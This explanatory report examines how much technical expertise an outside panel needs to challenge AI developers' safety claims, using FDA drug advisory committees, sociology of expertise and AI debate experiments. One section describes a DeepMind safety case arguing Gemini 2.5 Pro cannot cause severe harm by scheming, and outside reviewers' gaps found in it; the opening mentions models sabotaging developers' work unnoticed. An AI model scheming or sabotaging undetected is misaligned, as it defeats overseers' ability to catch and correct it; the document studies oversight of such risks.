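# How Much Technical Expertise an AI Oversight Panel Needs to Challenge Developers

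## What a panel must be able to do, and how to tell challenge from deference

Companies that develop advanced AI systems make claims about how safe those systems are, such as that a model gives no real help to someone building a weapon, or that it could not sabotage its developer's work without staff noticing. An oversight panel is a group outside the developer's management that reviews such claims or the decisions based on them. It may be a company board, a trust, an advisory committee or a group of citizens. Many panel members have never built an AI system, and it is an open question whether they can do more than take the developer's word. Other fields have faced the same difficulty for much longer. Outside committees review drugs and vaccines, ethics committees review experiments on people, juries listen to engineers contradict each other, and directors approve accounts they could not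 have prepared.

A technical member of a panel has training or working experience in the science or engineering under review, so a heart surgeon is technical on a panel about heart valves but nontechnical on one about language models. Challenge means questioning a developer's claim in a way that can expose an error, bring out missing evidence or change the decision. Deference means accepting a claim because of who makes it, without independently checking the reasons for it. A panel that checks the reasons and then agrees has not deferred, so it is hard to tell from outside whether a panel that agrees with a developer has deferred.

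Panels also differ in what they can do when they have doubts. The committees of outside specialists that advise the US Food and Drug Administration vote on a drug, but the agency makes the decision. A research ethics committee can veto a study by withholding its approval. The AI developer Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose main power is to elect company directors. These powers call for different skills. An advisory committee has to persuade, so its written reasons matter a lot. A panel with a veto can do harm by wrongly approving something or by holding up something useful. Trustees who appoint directors may never read a safety test, but they have to choose people who can and then judge whether they chose well.

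### The tasks that make up a challenge

Asking for evidence takes very little scientific knowledge. A lawyer can ask which version of a model the developer tested, who saw the results and what would have counted as a failure. But the lawyer needs a right to an answer. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) starts from the premise that the staff who carry out a developer's safety policy are well placed to know whether the company follows it, while nearly everyone else, including governments, is not.

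Noticing what is missing is harder. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind's researchers reasoned that a model would need both top human-level stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation, and their tests indicated that Gemini did not have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of this argument by six outsiders, who each worked on it about a day a week for three months. They found no definition of "severe harm". They could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or the model with its memory, tools and guardrails, or whether "internal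 deployment" covered a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

A careful contract lawyer might have caught all three. But the reviewers were using an assurance method that draws on older safety-critical industries and lists what a complete case should contain, which makes gaps much easier to see.

Whether a test supports a developer's claim is usually a technical question, even when the test looks simple. In July 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train at high speed into a flask of the type that carried spent nuclear fuel, with spectators and television cameras watching. The flask survived, and the board's chairman presented the result as proof that the transport method was safe. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, report that other experts noticed there were no rails beyond the point of impact, where a rail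 might have pierced the flask, and no wheels on the wagon, which might have dug into the ground and made the blow worse. Viewers apparently distrusted the chairman anyway, which was sensible, but they could not have learned about the missing rails from distrust alone.

The DeepMind reviewers found a similar gap between claim and evidence. One premise of the safety case was that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and its stated support was "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither, only a short analogy with human employees. As counterexamples, they cited the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and the 2012 failure at the trading firm Knight Capital, where bad code sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Neither failure required stealth.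 Producing these counterexamples takes technical knowledge, but of how software fails in practice rather than how to train a neural network.

Rerunning a test, however, requires someone with the technical skill to do it. DeepMind released its evaluations openly, so skilled outsiders can at least try. A panel without such people has to rely on an external technical reviewer, an organisation that tests a developer's systems or checks its safety analysis and reports what it finds.

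Technical members have no special standing in weighing risk against benefit. DeepMind researchers had written elsewhere that society, not the company, should decide how bad a harm must be to count as severe. With no answer from society, the reviewers picked a threshold themselves: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Computer science can't settle whether that threshold is right. Collins and Evans separate the technical phase of a decision from the political phase for this reason. In their thought experiment, London financiers buy the sheep farms in the English county of Cumbria overnight and keep the farmers on as managers. The financiers gain the owners' say in what happens to the sheep without gaining any of the farmers' knowledge about them.

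### Talking the science without doing it

Collins and Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, distinguish two kinds of expertise that bear on whether a panel member must be able to run a test to see what is wrong with it. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the technical work. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss the work competently with those who do it, without being able to do it oneself. Collins acquired interactional expertise by spending years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves.

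*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument from 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, then director of the gravitational-wave project LIGO. Barish held that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the noise level the project needed, so the planned 4-kilometre instruments only had to be longer. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running in the "power-recycled" configuration, which the big instruments would need to get enough light. It had not. Collins then asked whether that configuration could add noise of its own. Barish said that of course it could, but only "technical" noise, the boring kind that hard work removes.

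This is quite a good challenge from a nontechnical questioner. Like the DeepMind reviewers who asked about memory and tools, Collins was asking whether the thing tested was set up like the thing that would be used. But he had been immersed in the field for about five years by then, and he took the core of his argument from Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist. A panel that cannot hear from dissenting staff would have lacked the material for this challenge. Barish did not change his mind, and Collins accepted that the judgment was Barish's to make.

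Collins and Evans set a demanding standard for interactional expertise. They would ask how long a person has spent talking with the specialists, and whether the person knows, without being told, which published papers the specialists ignore. They also warn that a clear explanation of a science leaves people feeling that they understand it when they do not. Panel members who learn about AI mainly from a developer's well-made briefings run this risk.

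Collins and Evans think peer review relies on interactional expertise. *Spot the physicist* (2008), Physics World's review of their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, raises a serious objection. The reviewer would sooner trust a physicist from another field to referee a gravitational-wave paper than a sociologist who had mastered the language of gravitational-wave physics, because doing any kind of physics teaches mathematics, instrumentation and data handling. Collins and Evans call this referred expertise. They value it in managers of scientific projects but doubt that scientists in general have much authority outside their own specialisms. The DeepMind review gives the objection some support, since its reviewers used a method from safety engineering in other industries and still found gaps in an argument about AI, but one review by one team cannot settle the question.

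People can also have technical expertise without formal qualifications. After fallout from the Chernobyl disaster reached Cumbria, the local sheep farmers knew things about their animals and the hills that government scientists did not. The farmers had contributory expertise but no certificates, and the scientists were reluctant to take their advice.

### Choosing between experts

Many panel members will start with neither kind of expertise. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use when two experts disagree: how well each expert answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what credentials each has, what interests might bias them, and how often each has been right before.

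Goldman thinks track record may be the best of these, because claims that only experts can assess today often become ones that anybody can check later. In 2000, it took an astronomer to say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A panel can record a developer's forecasts, such as how often a model will fail in its first months of use, and compare them with the results. This works badly for rare catastrophes, because the panel may get no informative result until one happens.

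Interests are often easier to learn about. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Counting heads is the most treacherous of the five. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y be two experts who both endorse it. By Bayes' rule, their joint support shifts the odds on H by this factor:

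[P(X endorses | H true) ÷ P(X endorses | H false)] × [P(Y endorses | X endorses, H true) ÷ P(Y endorses | X endorses, H false)]

If Y follows X 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true, the second bracket is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, or 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. It adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Ten safety researchers who all rely on the same internal test therefore give a panel little more evidence than one would.

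Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that a novice needs expertise to apply any of these criteria in a live dispute. A well-prepared spokesman can outperform a real expert in debate. In long-running controversies such as the one over climate change, both sides include people with excellent credentials, accuse each other of biased interests, and dispute the track record. How much scientists ought to depend on one another varies from field to field, so an outsider cannot easily tell healthy agreement from groupthink. Levy argues that the criteria only extend trust that people already have, so people who begin by trusting the wrong sources will extend that misplaced trust.

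This argument is strong for a citizen reading the news but weaker for a panel, which can put written questions to both sides, hire staff and come back next month. Goldman deliberately assumed novices who must remain novices until they decide, whereas a panel member with a term of several years has time to learn. But a panel that hears only from the developer lacks even the second expert that Goldman's novices have for comparison.

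Recent experiments suggest that judges benefit from hearing a second expert who disagrees with the first. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technologies, before and after AI systems argued about it. When two systems took opposite sides, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single system argued for one answer, in a format built around the judge's questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below chance, so some of its gain may be drift back towards 50%, and 57.6% is too low a standard for approving anything. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessing claims about COVID-19 improved from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate. When a single advocate argued against the judges' starting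 view, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

However, hearing two sides does not prevent manipulation. In the rigged debates of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Experience judging debates did not make judges more accurate, and knowing the particular bias by name did not help them resist it.

### The case for technologists, and the case against

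One view is that nontechnical panels will defer to developers because they cannot do anything else. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared AI rules in the European Union, the United States and China with what researchers could deliver, and found that the rules often presupposed tools that did not exist. The EU's AI Act, for example, tells developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols. At the time, many risks had no evaluations, and researchers doubted whether the existing ones measured what they were meant to. A panel of lawyers could confirm that a developer had run its evaluations without learning how little the results meant. Reuel and colleagues therefore want more technical people inside governing institutions, though they grant that AI governance involves value-laden choices that no technical method can make.

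The opposing position is that technologists bring blind spots and industry ties. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (2023), computer scientist Mittelsteadt counted only four people with nontechnical backgrounds among the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee. The rest were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. His best example is a task force on whether the government should provide shared computing resources for AI research. Congress required its twelve leaders to be technical experts, although the underlying question, whether the cost of computing shuts out smaller players, is economic. Two paragraphs of the resulting 104-page report addressed that question. Mittelsteadt does not want to remove the experts, and agrees that most government bodies have too few of them.

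The two complaints about technologists, narrowness and conflicts of interest (financial or professional ties that could bias a member), are separate problems. An academic computer scientist may have a narrow view without a financial tie to any developer. More nontechnical seats would help with narrowness but might not reduce conflicts of interest, because a nontechnical member, such as an investor's lawyer, may also have financial ties to a developer. The evidence on each side is indirect. Reuel and colleagues studied the rules and the state of research, and Mittelsteadt's task force was designing a policy. Neither gives an example of a panel catching or missing a developer's bad claim.

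### Why approval rates say so little

How often a panel approves requests is a poor measure of its deference, as an invented example shows. A developer submits 100 release requests, of which 20 contain a hidden, serious flaw and 80 are sound. Panel A understands nothing and objects to 10% of requests at random. Panel B detects 60% of the flaws and wrongly objects to 10% of the sound releases. Panel C also understands nothing, but objects to 20% of requests at random.

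| Invented panel | Flaws caught (of 20) | Sound releases stopped (of 80) | Requests approved | Flawed releases approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 90 | 18 |
| B | 12 | 8 | 80 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 16 | 80 | 16 |

A and B approve similar numbers of releases, 90 and 80, though B catches six times as many flaws. B and C approve the same number, but C lets through twice as many flawed releases. A good panel may also appear more lenient over time. If the developer learns what B looks for and repairs 15 of the 20 flaws before submitting, B will catch three of the remaining five, wrongly stop nine or ten of the 95 sound releases, and approve about 87.

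Concordance, the share of cases in which an agency's final action matches the panel's majority vote, has a similar weakness. A high figure may mean that the panel persuaded the agency, or that both accepted the company's file.

Telling B from C requires knowing which objections were right, and that information is scarce for AI releases. Without it, one can still look at how a panel was equipped to object and what it did: who its members were, how many were technical, what information they could get, what staff or outside reviewers they had, what power they held, and what happened when they objected. What happened after an objection matters most when the panel has no veto, because the developer may acknowledge a sound objection and release the system anyway.

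## US drug advisory committees: how often the regulator follows the vote

The committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on drugs vote in public, so researchers can compare each vote with the agency's later decision. In the main studies, the two agreed between 78% and 88% of the time. It is harder to say how much of that agreement comes from the committees' influence.

### How a meeting runs

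The committees took their current form under a 1972 law on the government's use of outside experts, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. Most members are physicians and scientists who do not work for the agency. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* covers 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. Of these, 233 had a patient representative and 224 had a consumer representative, with an average of one of each. So nontechnical members usually attend but are heavily outnumbered.

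The FDA does not have to consult a committee about a drug, and usually it doesn't. It tends to call one for an important new type of medicine, or when a drug is in high demand but may have little benefit. Before the meeting, the company sets out its case and the agency's reviewers write a separate assessment. At the meeting, which takes between 5 and 18 hours and sometimes runs over several days, both sides present, members of the public can comment, and the committee questions the presenters and discusses the answers. The members then vote on the FDA's questions, and each explains their vote. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* used those explanations to look for members who struggled to fit their view into a yes or a no. The agency is free to ignore the result of the vote.

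All of this happens in public. *US FDA Advisory Panel Members' Assessment of Premarket Approval Process*, which collected the views of people who had served on the agency's panels, raises the concern that so much openness discourages frank discussion. The 1972 law probably would not let a panel meet in private.

The FDA staff assessment matters more to how much expertise a panel needs. FDA reviewers can see trial evidence that outsiders cannot, and they are trained to reanalyse it. A committee member who could not redo the statistics can still compare the staff's analysis with the drug company's and ask each side why the other is wrong.

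### Two readings of one melanoma trial

A meeting on July 30, 2026 shows what the second analysis adds. It considered RP1, a modified herpes virus that doctors inject into melanoma tumours, which the FDA had already rejected twice. In a trial with no comparison group, its maker, Replimune, had given RP1 with the immunotherapy drug nivolumab to 140 patients whose cancer had progressed on drugs of nivolumab's type. The company reported a response rate of 33.6%, the share of patients whose tumours shrank by a set amount or disappeared (Doherty, 2026, *How RP1 Plus Nivolumab Overcame Two CRLs to Win Approval in Melanoma*).

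The FDA's reviewers objected that the standard rules for measuring tumours were written for drugs that act throughout the body and were unreliable for injected tumours. Biopsies and surgery on some tumours might also have inflated the result. When the reviewers discounted patients whose measured tumours had all been injected or who had no measured tumours at the start, the response rate fell to 15.7%. A further analysis of the 89 remaining patients gave 24.7%.

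Those last two figures both represent 22 responders, who make up 15.7% of 140 patients and 24.7% of 89. The lower figure counts the 51 discounted patients as failures, while the higher one excludes them. Anyone who can do basic arithmetic could have noticed this and asked which denominator was fairer.

An oncologist should judge whether a response in an injected tumour counts at all. Replimune argued that the injections set off an immune attack throughout the body, and reported a response rate of 28.7% in uninjected tumours. It also argued that only 5% to 7% of such patients would respond to more immunotherapy of the same kind on its own.

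The FDA advisory committee voted 10 to 3 that the results for Replimune's melanoma drug were "evaluable and clinically meaningful". *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel* (Gardner, 2026) describes its members as "swatting away" the arguments of agency scientists. The FDA approved the drug a week later.

The same committee had met the day before to consider a cell therapy from Capricor Therapeutics for heart disease in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Agency scientists were sceptical of that treatment too, and this time the members agreed with them, voting 9 to 3 that the company had not shown "substantial evidence" of effectiveness (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). So the committee could side with either the agency or the company. Its members had the means to check the company's claims in both cases, though the vote counts don't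 show how many of them did.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined public documents from all FDA advisory committee meetings between 2008 and 2015, on medical devices as well as drugs. The agency followed the committee in 78% of the 376 meetings with votes. When they disagreed, the FDA was more restrictive than its advisers three quarters of the time. Disagreement was more common when the committee was divided, and more common over safety measures than over approvals. It was not associated with members' conflicts of interest, public speakers or press coverage.

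Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, looked only at drugs. They collected the minutes of 409 meetings between 2010 and 2021, excluded ties, votes replaced by a later vote and a few cases they could not classify, and compared the remaining 298 votes with what the FDA had done by November 30, 2022. The agency followed 262 of them, or 88%. In this study it looks more lenient than its advisers, since it approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported but declined to approve only 67% of those they opposed.

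Different lengths of follow-up probably explain most of this conflict. Zhang and colleagues allowed the FDA one year to act. Daval and colleagues measured new-drug approvals both at one year and at the end of 2022, and their results switch between the two points.

| Votes on new drugs | One year after the vote | By November 30, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, FDA approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
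| Committee against, FDA did not approve | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Disagreements where the FDA was stricter | 22 of 30 | 5 of 25 |
| Disagreements where the FDA was more lenient | 8 of 30 | 20 of 25 |

The last column has smaller totals because it leaves out the eight votes that a second vote replaced. At one year, 73% of the disagreements were drugs that the committee had backed and the FDA had not yet approved, close to the 75% that Zhang and colleagues found. Most of those drugs were eventually approved, but some drugs with a negative vote were also approved after the first year. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

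When the FDA approves a drug long after a no vote, it often isn't overruling the committee, because the company may have run another trial in the meantime. For six drugs, the FDA held a second meeting, the committee changed its vote from no to yes, and approval followed. But the agency rarely brought its advisers back, so in most cases those who had voted no never got to say whether the new evidence answered their objections.

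Some approvals clearly went against the advice. Committees voted that the FDA should delay its decisions on selinexor and olaparib until trial results came in, but it approved both drugs before the results were available. Advisers also wanted to wait for trial results on pembrolizumab for a type of breast cancer. The FDA did wait, but it did not ask the committee about the results.

### How much agreement chance would produce

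Committees mostly vote yes and the FDA mostly approves, so the two would often agree even if neither paid any attention to the other. By the end of 2022, Daval and colleagues had 207 votes on new drugs to compare. Committees had voted for 147 and against 60, and the FDA had approved 162 and not approved 45. If the approvals had fallen at random across the votes, the expected agreement would be:

(147/207 × 162/207) + (60/207 × 45/207) = 0.556 + 0.063 = 0.619, or about 62%

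The actual agreement was 182 of 207, or 88%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

(0.879 − 0.619) ÷ (1 − 0.619) = 0.68

The one-year figures give almost the same value, 0.69. Agreement between committees and the agency is therefore well above chance, but weaker than 88% suggests.

The FDA followed the committees' votes 88% of the time, but the negative votes matter more to an oversight panel than this overall rate. Committees opposed 60 of these drugs, and the FDA had approved a third of them by late 2022. The overall rate obscures these approvals because positive votes outnumber negative ones by more than two to one.

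### Why the agency and its advisers agree

The FDA may agree with its committees because they persuade it. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, told KFF Health News that agency staff find it "extremely useful" to hear other experts before they decide. Statistical evidence that the committees influence the agency is limited. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies and found only one, by Lavertu and Weimer (2011), designed to estimate the influence of committee votes. That study found that a larger share of yes votes made approval more likely and faster, after accounting for factors such as the drug's novelty and the attention its disease received.

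But the committee and the agency look at the same evidence, so a convincing trial will persuade each of them separately. Forrest and colleagues point out that few of the studies took the strength of that evidence into account. Unless a study does so, it can't show how much the vote itself influenced the agency's decision.

Advisers might also be good at predicting what the agency will do. The staff assessment gives them strong hints, and a committee that repeated it would probably achieve high concordance without influencing anything. At least some committees have disagreed with the staff. The RP1 vote went against the staff, and so did a unanimous vote in June 2026 supporting a flu vaccine from Moderna. The FDA had refused to review that vaccine earlier in the year. Two days before the meeting, its scientists were still pointing out shortcomings in the data (Alvarado, 2026, *FDA staff scrutinizes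 evidence supporting Moderna's flu vaccine*).

The agency rejected RP1 twice, then approved it within a week of a favourable committee vote, but its leadership had changed in the meantime. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May 2026, and Vinay Prasad, who ran the division responsible for vaccines and gene therapies, had left shortly before. A former FDA official told BioSpace that the direct reason for the July dates was that the new leaders wanted more committee meetings. The events are equally consistent with the vote persuading these leaders and with the vote giving them support against their own scientists for an approval they already favoured.

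The FDA also chooses which drugs go to a committee. Forrest and colleagues report that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone through one fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021, and they warn that the agreement between the agency and its committees may be "partly artifactual" if the agency is selective about when it consults them. This selection would raise the agreement rate if the FDA avoided committees that might embarrass it, but should lower the rate if the FDA saved committees for the hardest decisions. Daval and colleagues found no clear trend in agreement as meetings became rarer, so both effects remain possible.

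The wording of the question may also affect the vote. The FDA objected that the RP1 trial was not "adequate and well-controlled", a legal standard for evidence, but the committee voted on whether the results were "evaluable and clinically meaningful", which sounds easier to satisfy. The day before, the question on Capricor's therapy was about "substantial evidence". Nobody knows how the votes would have gone if the wordings had been swapped, but a panel that cannot write its own questions has less control over what its vote means.

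*FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reports that the FDA rejected the therapy in November 2026 and accused the company of "serious data integrity violations". Capricor disputes the agency's account, according to *A Letter That Never Arrived* (Corbit, 2026). A researcher would score this case as concordance, because the committee voted no and the FDA declined to approve. But the committee had judged whether the results were convincing, while the FDA alleged that the data behind them were unsound. Finding such problems generally requires inspecting the original trial records, which a day of presentations can't replace.

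### Aducanumab

The FDA's best-known decision to overrule a committee was its 2021 approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. The committee had voted almost unanimously against the drug, with substantial concerns about both its effectiveness and its safety.

A congressional inquiry later called the review process "atypical" and found that the FDA and Biogen had collaborated inappropriately. If agency staff have worked on an application with the company, their assessment may give the committee the same point of view as the company's presentation. In this case the advisers had enough expertise to object anyway. They could not stop the approval, but their vote made it much harder for the agency to defend. Daval and colleagues cite the episode as an example of how an agency damages its reputation when it overrules advisers without adequate justification.

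Five years earlier the FDA had approved another Duchenne drug, eteplirsen, after a negative vote and a strong campaign by patients. The official in charge had raised the concern that a rejection could threaten the manufacturer's finances, and overruled both the committee and the agency's own scientific reviewers. In both cases the objection was public before the decision, so outsiders could at least ask the FDA why the objection had not been enough.

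### Fewer meetings and a different kind of panel

An agency can avoid a negative vote by not holding a meeting. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. Meetings with votes on new drugs fell from 26 in 2012 to 8 in 2021. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including the cost of preparing a meeting, greater reliance on internal reviews and disruption from the pandemic.

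The decline became much steeper in 2025. In April the FDA laid off most or all of the staff who prepared individual meetings in its drug and biologics divisions, according to Pink Sheet's *Recent And Upcoming FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, though it called some back. In September the head of the drug division, George Tidmarsh, said that committee votes on individual drugs were no longer needed. He argued that they took a tremendous amount of work and had become redundant because the FDA had begun to publish letters explaining its rejections.

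Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that a committee can comment before the agency decides, while the public sees a letter only afterward. Lurie is right about the timing, which matters because outside experts can find bad reasoning in a published rejection letter but are too late to change that decision. Rejection letters also provide no information about drugs that the FDA approves.

The investment bank Jefferies counted seven meetings in 2025, and the FDA went against the committee in three of them, compared with 16% of the time between 2020 and 2024. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* lists the three: approvals of the cancer drugs Zusduri and Blenrep after negative votes, and one rejection after a positive vote. With only seven meetings, three or more disagreements would occur about 9% of the time even if the true rate had stayed at 16%.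 Jefferies also counts meetings more narrowly than Daval and colleagues, with only five in 2020, so the two sets of figures can't be read as one trend.

After July 2025 the FDA went nine months without a committee meeting on a drug application. During 2025 Makary held a series of "expert panels" on subjects such as talc, infant formula, antidepressants in pregnancy and hormone therapy for menopause. The FDA describes them as roundtable discussions where individual experts may recommend regulatory action.

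*Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026) summarises an article by Daval and Kesselheim on how these panels differ from advisory committees. Committee members serve continuing terms, are screened for conflicts of interest before each meeting, and discuss and vote on the agency's questions. Expert panellists appeared once, gave short talks, did not answer questions from the FDA, and were not screened for conflicts beforehand.

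*The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees* (Zuckerman, 2025) reports that a 12-member panel met in July 2025 and recommended that the FDA remove the boxed warnings, the most prominent kind, from hormone therapy products. Zuckerman, a critic of the agency who attended, says that FDA commissioner Makary had picked the members and already wanted the warnings removed. In November the FDA announced the removal, and Makary said the change was "based on" the panel. If this were scored like a committee vote, it would count as perfect agreement. Most of the members had relevant expertise, but they had no contrary analysis to examine and, on Zuckerman's account, nobody there was likely to supply one.

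Makary complained that the regular committees are bureaucratic and long, and often have conflicts of interest, according to Inside Health Policy's *FDA To Proceed With 'Expert Panels' Amid HRT Conflict Concerns* (2025). But researchers told the same outlet that almost all the hormone panel's members stood to gain financially from the change. Daval and Kesselheim also doubt that the expert panels are legal. The 1972 law requires an agency to give notice and publish documents when it seeks advice from a group, and the FDA appears to rely on a 1993 court ruling that the law does not cover people who advise as "a collection of individuals".

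Committee meetings on drug applications resumed at the end of April 2026, and the new leadership scheduled more. At least one outcome would disappoint a sceptic of industry. On July 23 a committee considered four peptides, short chains of amino acids that are popular with wellness influencers. The FDA had restricted them three years earlier over safety concerns, and nobody had tested them rigorously for the proposed uses. Fidler (2026) reports in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that narrow majorities voted to let specialised pharmacies make them. The vote on two of the four was 8 to 6 with one abstention. The week before, some FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest on the panel.

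The committee that heard the RP1 and Capricor cases had only four standing members that July. Twelve people voted on Capricor's therapy and thirteen on RP1, so at least eight of the votes each day came from people the FDA had brought in temporarily. The FDA did not have to name them until two days beforehand.

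## Who sits on drug committees and how that changes the vote

Temporary members usually cast about half of the votes on a drug committee, a smaller share than they had for RP1 or Capricor's therapy. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists 658 temporary and 657 permanent voters across 88 meetings, with a median of 15 per meeting. Permanent members generally serve for several years. The FDA invites temporary members to a particular meeting because they know the disease or the type of drug on the agenda. So for each meeting, the agency picks about half of the people who will judge its own scientists' analysis.

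### Specialists invited for one meeting

Chaudhry and colleagues worked out how the temporary and permanent members of each committee would have voted on their own. The temporary members' majority matched the FDA's later action in 77 of the 88 meetings (87.5%) and the permanent members' majority in 71 (80.7%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the temporary members' majority disagreed with the agency, it favoured the product in 9 of 11 cases, meaning that it wanted the FDA to approve the product or leave its safety label unchanged. The permanent members' majority favoured the product in 10 of its 17 disagreements.

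Chaudhry and colleagues report this last difference as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.03, but Fisher's exact test comparing 9 in 11 with 10 in 17 gives about 0.25. Their data also allow a more direct comparison, using the 18 meetings where either the temporary or the permanent members agreed with the FDA, but not both. The temporary members took the product's side in 12 of these meetings and the permanent members in 6. If both groups were equally likely to take the product's side, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time.

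If temporary members really are more favourable, one possible reason is that specialists in a disease treat patients who have run out of options. Chaudhry and colleagues had no measure of members' expertise, so they could not test this.

There is better evidence that experience on committees makes members more cautious. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) covers 49 of these meetings. Temporary members held three quarters of the voting seats, but being temporary made no significant difference to how a member voted. Each additional meeting a member had attended, however, raised the odds of a vote against approval by about 10%.

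### Voting one at a time

Until the summer of 2007, committee members voted aloud in seating order, each explaining their vote before the next member spoke. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) quotes the first member the chairman called on in a 1999 vote on the painkiller Vioxx: "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." The committee backed the drug unanimously. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004, after evidence emerged that it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke.

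Herding means voting against one's own assessment because others have voted the other way. When members vote in turn, the twelfth has already heard eleven opinions. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) reports that the FDA worried early votes could create "momentum", perhaps without later voters noticing. Since August 2007 all members have voted at the same time, at first by raising their hands and later by machine, and they explain their votes only after the count.

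An invented committee of nine shows what herding can cost. Suppose each member is right 60% of the time and judges independently. The majority is right whenever at least five members are:

P(5 right) + P(6) + P(7) + P(8) + P(9) = 0.251 + 0.251 + 0.161 + 0.060 + 0.010 = 0.733

If nine committee members judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right about 73% of the time. If eight of them copy the first voter, the committee is right only 60% of the time, the same as one member alone. If the first three judge independently and the other six follow the majority of those three, the figure is about 65%.

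The nine independent members would all agree only about 1% of the time, while the nine who copy would always agree. A 9–0 vote may therefore reflect only one person's judgment, even though it looks like the strongest possible advice. Simultaneous voting prevents copying during the vote, but it cannot make members fully independent because they have all read the same briefing documents.

Unanimous votes became much rarer after the change. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, published in *Management Science*, examined 1,091 voting questions from 563 drug and device meetings between 1999 and 2016. About 45% of votes were unanimous under the old procedure and 26% under the new one. Newham and Midjord, who looked only at drug committees and over slightly different years, found a similar drop from 48% to 29%.

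### How much of the agreement was herding

A unanimous vote may just mean that the evidence was clear, so the drop does not by itself show how many members had been herding. Newham and Midjord built a statistical model to separate herding from independent agreement, using data on 10,466 individual votes. In the model, each member forms a private view of the drug. Some vote on that view alone, while "herd types" also treat the earlier votes as evidence. The exact sequence of votes before 2007 helps show how many members were herd types, and the votes after 2007 show how members behave when they have nobody to follow.

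Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of the panelists were willing to herd, but that only 9% of the sequential votes were herd votes. The share is lower because a willing member changes their vote only when the earlier votes go against their own view and they hold that view weakly. On a committee of twelve, 9% is roughly one vote per question. One vote rarely changes the result, but it can turn an 11–1 vote into a unanimous one and hide the only objection.

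The estimated share of herd types was also higher among temporary members (about 55%) than among regular members (38%). When members voted in sequence, first-time members were also more likely to side with the majority of votes already cast. The FDA invites temporary members for their specialised knowledge, yet on this estimate they were more easily swayed. Experience on committees may give a member more confidence to dissent than knowledge of a disease does.

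According to the Management Science study, a model of this kind leaves out the discussion, which takes up most of the day. Members who expect to hear other people's votes before casting their own have less reason to draw out those people's views beforehand. Under simultaneous voting, members who stay quiet during the discussion risk voting without understanding the problem or their colleagues' views on it.

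To test this, the researchers used software that places words with similar meanings close together, then measured how widely each meeting's words were spread. Discussions covered a wider range of subjects after 2007. Members also directed more of their questions to each other and shared speaking time more equally. When the researchers accounted for the wider discussion, the estimated effect of the voting rule on unanimity fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that most of the lost unanimity came from members hearing more reasons to disagree.

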